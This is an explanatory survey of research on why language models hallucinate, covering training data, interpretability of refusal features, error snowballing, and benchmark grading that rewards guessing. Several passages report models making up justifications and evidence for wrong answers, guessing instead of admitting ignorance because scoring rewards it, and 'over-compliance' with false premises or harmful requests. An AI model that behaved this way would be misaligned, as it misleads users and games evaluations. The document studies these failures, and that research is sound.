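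Popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, can enter a model this way. Kalai and Vempala mention another researcher's term for these, "imitative falsehoods". Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models reproduced conspiracy theories from their training text, and add that post-training reduces some such errors. That is plausible, because developers can look for widely known misconceptions and correct them. An obscure error that a few websites have copied from each other is much harder to find.

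Text that was true when it was written can also be false by the time a user asks about it. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and changed it back in September 2022. A model whose training text ended in early 2022 could have learned the name Nur-Sultan and still given the wrong answer a year later. Newer text does not fix this immediately, because the old answer may appear more often than the new one for years after a change. The proofs do not cover this problem because they assume that facts stay the same.

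### Patterns the model represents badly

Some false answers occur because a model cannot represent the pattern it needs, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". Because the previous two words are "out of" in both cases, a trigram model must assign the same probabilities to the next word. If the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong half the time at any temperature. At temperature zero, it always completes the same one of the two incorrectly.

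Modern models can use far more of the preceding text, but some information in it is still hard for them to use. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so its input doesn't show every letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The answer follows from the question, so the error didn't come from a gap in the training text, and working through the problem differently was enough to fix it.

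Invented references are harder to explain. Authors and institutions list publications on web pages, CVs and indexes, so most titles should appear in the training text several times, and the result about facts seen only once doesn't explain why models would make them up. Yet when the same researchers asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. The correct title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and the year is 2001.

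The invented title is close in subject to the real one, which is consistent with a network that has learned what dissertation titles in the field look like without storing this one exactly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may be the cause, and note that a database of titles taken from the same training text would be more reliable. Kalai and Vempala had already used this point to justify having a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one drawn only from its training text.

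## How the network fails to recognise that it does not know

When ChatGPT invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, it could have answered "I don't know" instead. The logits determine which of the two it gives, and the network computes them before temperature is applied. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have found some of the internal signals that affect this choice.

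The network represents each token in a text by a list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. The final hidden state of the last token determines the logits. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers call such a direction a feature. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of many thousands.

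A feature that tends to be active before false answers might have no effect on them. Researchers test this by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model is running and seeing whether the answer changes. Some of the studies below did this, and others only measured correlations.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer when a user asks which sport is played by Michael Batkin, whose name is unfamiliar to the model. The researchers traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features, which raise the score of an opening such as "I apologize". These features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become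 active and suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they turned on the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess. When they turned down the same features for the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical".

The same failure occurs without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers reduced the features' activity enough, the model declined to answer. The features respond to the name, but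 answering requires a particular fact, which the model may not have stored. Once the refusal is suppressed, the most likely continuation is a title that suits a researcher in that field.

This is causal evidence, but it comes from only a few prompts, and the account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Turning on the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, although the account suggests it would. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

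Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, then looked for features that separated names the model had facts about from names it got entirely wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, a "known" feature is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" feature is active on "Turquoise Submarine", which does not exist. Adding the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Removing that feature from the network's weights made refusals much rarer, but adding the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

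Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Components called attention heads move information from the name to the position where the answer will begin. When they added the "unknown" feature, these heads gave the name less weight, even when the name was famous, so less of the stored information could reach the answer. The features came from the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing signal.

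Refusal is not the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B with greedy decoding. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training text ended, nearly all of which were questions that mention a year, and it attempted every question about older facts, even obscure ones. Answering therefore seems to be this model's default, with a recent date triggering refusal. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which default a model has.

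Kazei then found a direction that separates Qwen's refusals from its false answers, and added it to the hidden state just before the first token. On 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, adding a large multiple of the direction made nearly every reply open like a refusal, usually with the "As" of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% of the replies ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to state a falsehood. Forcing replies to begin with those words, without changing the hidden state, had about the same effect. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into false answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction controls how a reply opens but has little influence on whether the model can supply the fact.

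### Neurons that predict false answers

A feature is usually spread over many neurons, the units that each produce one number. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons associated with hallucination. They asked models trivia questions ten times each at T = 1 and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. Selecting only consistent results excludes errors caused by an unlucky draw. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer, with a penalty that favoured using as few neurons as possible.

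In six models, the classifier needed at most 0.035% of the neurons. On new trivia questions, half of which the models had answered falsely, it was right 70% to 84% of the time, against 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about made-up things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", it was right at least 72% of the time in five of the models, but only 43% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than tossing a coin.

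In the intervention, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models went along with a bad request. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, or help with something harmful. These responses rose by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues call this tendency "over-compliance" and see hallucination as one form of it. The evidence that the neurons cause over-compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause wrong answers to ordinary questions.

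Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on two small Gemma models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a false answer gets a higher warning score than a correct one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUROC ranged from 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones, so the neurons do carry a signal.

Switching off the nine neurons found in Gemma 3 4B slightly lowered its accuracy on trivia, from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. In the medical version of the model, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. If the neurons caused false answers, accuracy might be expected to rise. One possible explanation is that the scoring counts refusals as wrong, so a model that refused more often instead of guessing would appear less accurate, but whether this happened cannot be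 determined from the accuracy figures alone.

Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B across three sets of questions each had activity that correlated at above 0.7 with that of a neuron outside the selection. A classifier restricted to a few neurons chooses among such correlated neurons more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons are therefore useful for detection, but it would be wrong to conclude that hallucination is located in them. Gao and colleagues themselves report that simply suppressing them is not enough to control hallucination.

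### Relations that produce an answer for any subject

Whether a model declines also depends on what the question asks for. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, compared relations, such as the one that connects a landmark (the subject) to its country (the object). The network represents both by embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A relation is linear if a single formula takes the embedding s of any subject approximately to the embedding o of its object:

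o ≈ W s + b

Here W is a matrix (a table of numbers) that multiplies s, and b is a list of numbers. Each relation has its own W and b, which stay the same for every subject.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first is 5 for countries and 0 for everything else. The second is different for each country, and each landmark has the same second number as its country. The formula "set the first number to 5 and keep the second" then turns any of these landmarks into its country. Lu and colleagues made up a landmark called Tedoso Hall. Its embedding also has a second number, so the formula turns it into a point among the countries, and the nearest country becomes the answer. A lookup table would have no row for Tedoso Hall, but multiplication and addition always give a result. One of the models tested placed Tedoso Hall in the United States.

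No such formula gives the name of a company's chief executive, so the network has to store each pair separately. The hypothesis is that when it has stored nothing about a company, no name is a strong candidate, and a refusal is therefore more likely.

To measure linearity, Lu and colleagues fitted the formula to some real pairs and tested it on others. The score was how much closer in direction the formula moved the subject's embedding to the object's. In their examples, company and chief executive scored 0.62, star and constellation 0.92, and landmark and country 0.94. They then tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, asking each 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination. The models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For two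 larger models, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.58.

Lu and colleagues stress that they have no direct evidence of the mechanism because they did not intervene on the embeddings. They also measured linearity on real subjects but hallucination on made-up ones. The correlation of 0.58 comes from only 15 relations, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.84. Another possible explanation is that a question about a country has few plausible answers, which makes guessing easier regardless of the embeddings' geometry. Their checks suggest that linearity has some predictive value beyond this, but they do not fully separate the effect of linearity from that of having few plausible answers.

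When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were right more often for linear relations. Their false answers about linear relations were also more plausible, typically naming a real country or company, but the wrong one. For less linear relations, the models often made up the object, as when one named a nonexistent Salomon Menuhin as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. A reader who looks up an invented name is more likely to notice the error.

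### When the answer is already in the prompt

Even when the prompt supplies the facts, so that the model doesn't have to recall them, its answer can differ from them. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B questions about films, along with a list of facts such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The list always contained the facts needed to answer the question, and the model used greedy decoding.

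They computed two scores for each answer. The first compares the model's attention to the facts on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer with its attention to the rest of the list. The second measures how closely the hidden states match the supplied facts while the model writes its answer. They then split the answers at the median of each score to form four groups. The table below shows each group's hallucination rates. The two-step questions require combining two facts, and the last column is for questions about tables.

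| Attention to shortest path | Match with supplied facts | One-step | Two-step | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

At each level of attention, answers that matched the supplied facts more closely were less often false. Li and colleagues conclude that hallucination is tied to a failure to integrate those facts, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. The role of attention is less clear. They treat concentration on the shortest path as a shortcut, but for a one-step question that path is the fact that contains the answer, which may be why the third row has a higher error rate than the fourth.

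These are correlations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they are weak. On one-step questions, neither score alone had a correlation with correctness above 0.15 in absolute value. A classifier that combined the two did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B, while the probability of the chosen tokens predicted correctness no better than chance. However, computing the attention score for these questions requires knowing the correct answer, because the path leads to it, so a detector in everyday use would need a substitute.

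### Signals that the top token does not express

A model can state a falsehood even when its hidden state contains information that could help predict the error. Ferrando and colleagues examined only questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined. Before the answer began, a feature associated with undisclosed or unknown information tended to be more active when the answer was going to be wrong (AUROC 0.73). This correlation does not show that the feature affects the answer.

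The warning can be present without changing the answer because it is only one contribution to the logits. Suppose it raises the opening of a refusal to a logit of 2, features for sport raise "Tennis" to 3, and every other option has negligible probability. The model then declines 27% of the time at T = 1, but always answers "Tennis" at temperature zero. To use the warning, developers would have to strengthen its effect on the logits or have a separate program read the hidden state and withhold the answer. Training that rewards guessing may work against the first approach. With an AUROC of 0.73, the separate program would rate the right answer as more doubtful in 27% of comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, so it would also block some right answers.

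Sometimes the hidden state also contains the correct answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that a simple classifier reading the hidden states often picks the right option when the model picks a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes extreme cases in which a model's internal scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

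Kazei cautions that such classifiers may rely more on the question than on the model's own state. A model is likely to answer a question about an obscure film incorrectly, and a program can guess that from the wording alone. On Kazei's questions, Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state improved predictions of correctness by no more than about 3 percentage points over the best predictor that used only the question. On PopQA, a public question set, the improvement was about 4 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei points out that Meta's post-training taught Llama 3 to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. That may explain the difference, though no experiment has isolated the effect of this training.

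*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. If so, they can show that the model doesn't recognise a name like Michael Batkin, but not that a fact it learned is wrong. A model that learned from mistaken text that Sydney is Australia's capital would recall this just as it recalls that Paris is France's, and its hidden state might give no sign of the error.

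## How early words and long chains of steps carry errors forward

A model computes each token from the ones already written, so a bad early choice can cause more errors later. Temperature zero doesn't prevent this, because greedy decoding never revisits an earlier choice.

### The best next word and the best answer

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, as the earlier example of the employee's salary showed. The same can happen with a name. Suppose a user asks who wrote an obscure novel. In this invented example the author is Mary Lane, and only three names have any chance:

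| Answer | First name | Surname, given the first name | Whole name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hart | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| John Webb | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Mary Lane | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Greedy decoding picks "John" first only because two different answers begin with it. It then picks "Hart", although "John Hart" has a probability of 0.30 and the correct name has 0.45.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that sampling at a low temperature differs from favouring the most probable whole sequences, although people often confuse the two. At T = 0.5, the program squares the probability of each first name and rescales, which raises John's share from 55% to 60%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the whole names instead would give Mary Lane 57%.

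A long answer has too many possible versions to compare, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program writes a passage, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and keeps or rejects the new version depending largely on which is more probable. With no extra training, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on some programming tasks. But in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that such methods do not reach their target distribution with a realistic amount of computing. Writing several versions at once and periodically keeping the most probable ones gave most of the same gains. When the researchers trained models to match the target directly, this was more accurate than low-temperature sampling only if the model already suited the task fairly well. A better search finds answers that are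 probable under the model, whether or not they are true, so it would still have returned Mary Lane if the novelist had been John Webb.

Real models often pass over a correct answer at the first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that, across 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer still had a non-trivial probability at that point in 16% to 47% of hallucinations, and the share rose with model size. These figures don't show how many of the errors a whole-sequence search would fix, since a correct answer can have some probability and still be less probable than a false one.

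### Answers that come before the working

People often answer a yes-or-no question first and explain afterwards, and chatbots trained on their writing did the same. This is a problem when the answer takes several steps to work out. The network does a limited amount of computation per token, and theoretical results suggest this is too little for tasks such as testing whether a large number is prime. The opening "Yes" or "No" is then partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

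Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with greedy decoding. They asked three sets of 500 questions: whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime (it always was), whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had), and whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities (this was never possible). The models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The table shows how often they were wrong, with and without the added instruction "Let's think step by step".

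| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |

The models gave a justification for every wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims this way, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In what Zhang and colleagues call snowballing, an early error leads the model to state further falsehoods that it would otherwise reject. The recognition rates may overstate what the models knew, because the claims were all false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also score well.

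Raising the temperature hardly helped. At settings of 0, 0.6 and 0.9, ChatGPT's average error rate stayed between 58% and 60%, and GPT-4's between 82% and 83%. The step-by-step instruction helped much more because it made the models write their reasoning before their answer.

### What changes when a model reasons first

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their working before they answer, without being told to. This removes much of the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023, because a model can try some divisions before it writes "Yes" or "No". Writing out the working does not make factual answers reliable, however. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, including on factual questions.

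One reason is that the reasoning can start from a mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined how open-weight reasoning models solve interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. When a model misread the screenshot, it typically did so in the first few steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on that misreading. The models questioned the misreading at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. They often made up visual evidence to support it. A misread picture is a hard case, because further text cannot supply a detail the model missed.

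Something similar happens with facts the model has not learned. Extra reasoning steps can help it work out a division, but they cannot supply a missing date. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a response from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, that began by expressing uncertainty, became more confident, and ended with a false answer. With longer reasoning, false answers appeared earlier and recurred more often, frequently with invented details.

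Two experiments changed what a model was committed to and observed what it wrote next. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) altered models' internal states to push them towards a wrong answer, and the models then made up support for it or wrote reasoning that did not lead to their conclusion. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced a fact that an answer had already stated and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the effect also held in a reasoning model. The models corrected themselves in none of the 111 original answers. However, they mostly did not know the facts in question, and it made no detectable difference whether the replacement was true. Later text clearly depended on the earlier statement, but only one of the 111 errors met the study's test for a model that knew the right answer and was led away from it.

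Reasoning models do check their work, often at length. In eight models that *First Try Matters* (2025) tested on mathematics, over 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. A low share is partly expected, because a model whose first answer is usually right has little to correct. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives more direct evidence. DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five wrong answers by checking after it had answered, and all five fixes were to formatting. Prompts that asked for the cause of an error and for a different strategy did correct some failed attempts.

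### Memorised paths and shortcuts

Some errors in multi-step reasoning come from links between facts that the model learned in training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* by training small models from scratch on networks of points joined by one-way links. Each model had to write a path from one point to another. Because the researchers had built the networks, they could check every link in the path.

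In one experiment, the prompt listed the links the models were allowed to use, which were only some of those in the full network. Early in training, the models often wrote paths that were valid in the full network but used links missing from the list. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse. With enough training examples, the models learned to follow the list, but with very few examples, the errors persisted however long training continued. A chatbot makes the same kind of error if a document describes an unusual reporting line and the chatbot gives the usual one.

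The other failure, path compression, appeared later in training. The prompt gave only the start and end points, so the models had to rely on memory. Their accuracy was nearly perfect at first but then fell, from 0.97 to 0.85 in a network of 1,000 points divided into 50 clusters. The models had begun to skip steps, most often jumping to a point three links away, and they favoured points with many outgoing links. If the training text repeatedly contains the path David → John → Kim, "Kim" often appears soon after "David", and its score can exceed that of "John", the true next step. The model then states a direct link between David and Kim that does not exist.

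The researchers also turned paths through a network of 500 people into short stories, trained models on the stories, and tested the models at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The models skipped the fewest people early in training and never returned to that level, even though their training loss was lower by the end. The models were small and trained repeatedly on the same material, so it is uncertain how much of this decline occurs in commercial models.

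### How errors compound over many steps

Rare errors add up over many reasoning steps, just as implausible tokens do over a long answer. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that t steps are all right is p^t. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of getting fifty steps right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement per step allows about ten times as many steps. If the steps add no error, as in exact logical inference, the chain can be any length without becoming less reliable.

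In practice, the error rate may not stay constant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models at temperature zero on eight kinds of task that require keeping exact track of something that changes at every step, including program variables, logic circuits and database queries. In the main task, a model had to rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items and write out the list after each swap. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy by the minimum number of swaps needed.

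| Swaps needed | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% |

Guo and colleagues define the "deterministic horizon" as the depth at which accuracy falls below 50%. This horizon ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini, a reasoning model. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. Encouraging them to reason longer added about one percentage point. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions also added about one point on these harder puzzles.

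The decline was steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Guo and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. At 30 steps, a constant 2% error rate would give a 55% chance of success, while the rising rate gives 35%, close to the measured 34%. This agreement is not an independent test, because they fitted the rate to the same results. They suggest that the network's attention to the current state of the list weakens as the text grows, but their evidence is a correlation.

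The horizon is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Llama 3.3 70B has a later horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps versus 22), but it solved fewer of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. The limit of 8,192 tokens on visible output may have cut off some long solutions. The newest model in the study dates from November 2025.

The number of steps a model can complete also depends heavily on the task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words at once. With at least 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, handled over 100 words, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Addition is easier to keep track of than a changing list, since a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate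 groups. The results still rule out a general limit of about 30 steps for language models.

### When self-correction breaks the pattern

The formula p^t assumes that one error ruins the whole chain, but this is not true if the model finds and fixes the error. Suppose each step is 99% reliable and a check after each step repairs nine errors out of ten. Each step is then effectively 99.9% reliable, and the chance of completing fifty steps rises from 61% to 95%.

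Past errors can also make new ones more likely. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong sums into the conversation history. More wrong answers made later steps less accurate, even in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Changing the temperature did not alter the general pattern of decline in their task. But Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled were equally accurate whether the earlier answers were right or wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

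A check helps only if it does not repeat the original mistake. If a model claims that 13 is a factor of 9677, dividing 9677 by 13 exposes the error, because the division is a new calculation. If a model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, asking it again will probably produce the same date.

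## Why models guess instead of declining to answer

A model that never learned someone's birthday could reply "I don't know", and developers can make that reply more likely in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages post-training that makes it less likely.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." A model therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses an unknown birthday, and no chance if it declines to answer.

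Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives at least one response a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. A test-taker who doesn't know the right answer can still assign each response a probability of earning the point. Those probabilities can't all be zero, because at least one response does earn it. At least one answer therefore has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. They call the proof trivial, but it covers every kind of model, including those that can search the web and find nothing useful.

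Suppose two models are identical except that, when unsure, one always declines to answer and the other guesses. Even if the first never states a falsehood, the second will rank higher on a long enough benchmark of this kind.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept confident wrong answers, so a confident guess can score higher on average than its chance of being right.

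### How grading affects training

Developers run benchmarks after training a model, but they use the scores to decide which version to release and which training methods to keep. Many also train with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a model's guesses on hard questions are right 20% of the time. If a right answer gets one point and a wrong answer gets zero, guessing averages 0.2 points and declining gets 0, so training makes guessing more common. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and the same training makes declining more common.

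This part of the argument has less support than the arithmetic. The 2025 paper surveys benchmarks but reports no experiment comparing the same model trained under two grading rules. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations and claims only that they set the wrong incentives. Post-training can also create errors in other ways. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and others (2024), in which training a model on new facts lowered its hallucination rate at first and later raised it.

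Developers already have tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more would help much. They compare the problem with chatbots' habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One test can be enough to fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't affect scores on other benchmarks. But models lose points on nearly all of those benchmarks when they decline to answer, so a developer who improves a model's score on one hallucination test may lower its scores on the other benchmarks.

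### A stated penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t and an instruction to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

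This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper mistakenly gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) An answer held with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 under ordinary grading. Under the new rule, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better.

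| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Earlier versions of the American SAT used them, and several Indian entrance exams use or have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, harsh penalties favor cautious models and mild ones favor bold models, so developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. A model that is told the threshold can adjust to it, so a single model could be the best at every threshold.

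Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for answering exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model does not have to give a probability, which avoids unnatural replies such as saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

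The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence. A model with 95% confidence that Sydney is Australia's capital will answer "Sydney" even at t = 0.9. A high threshold also blocks correct answers. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, declining them all at t = 0.75 prevents 40 errors and loses 60 correct answers.

A vaguer answer can avoid some of that loss. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer about Adam Kalai's birthday, and a model might have good reason to name the season without knowing the date. Kalai and colleagues mention other ways to express uncertainty, including hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question. Their scoring rule doesn't account for these, since it covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and it treats all errors as equally serious.

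### How often models decline

Alongside the 2025 paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns below show scores in points per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages using the penalties above. The bottom row is a program that declines every question.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
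|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini is slightly better. It attempted 51 more questions out of every 100, and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the comparison to show that ranking models by accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. But the two models differ in more than how often they decline, and over half of the answers the cautious one gave were false. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it would score below the program that always declines. SimpleQA has no penalty, though, so these scores don't show how the model would behave if it were told of one.

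The larger GPT-5 declined to answer far less often than gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares versions from August and October 2025, which answered 46% and 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 49% and 52%. That leaves only about 5% and 4% that they declined. Both versions gave correct answers and wrong answers about twice as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

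Independent testers have since built a ranking that penalises errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025 with about 6,000 questions, of which it published 600. They cover business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues cite the argument about guessing and define the score as

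100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions)

Declined questions and partly right answers score zero. This scoring is the rule above with t = 0.5, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

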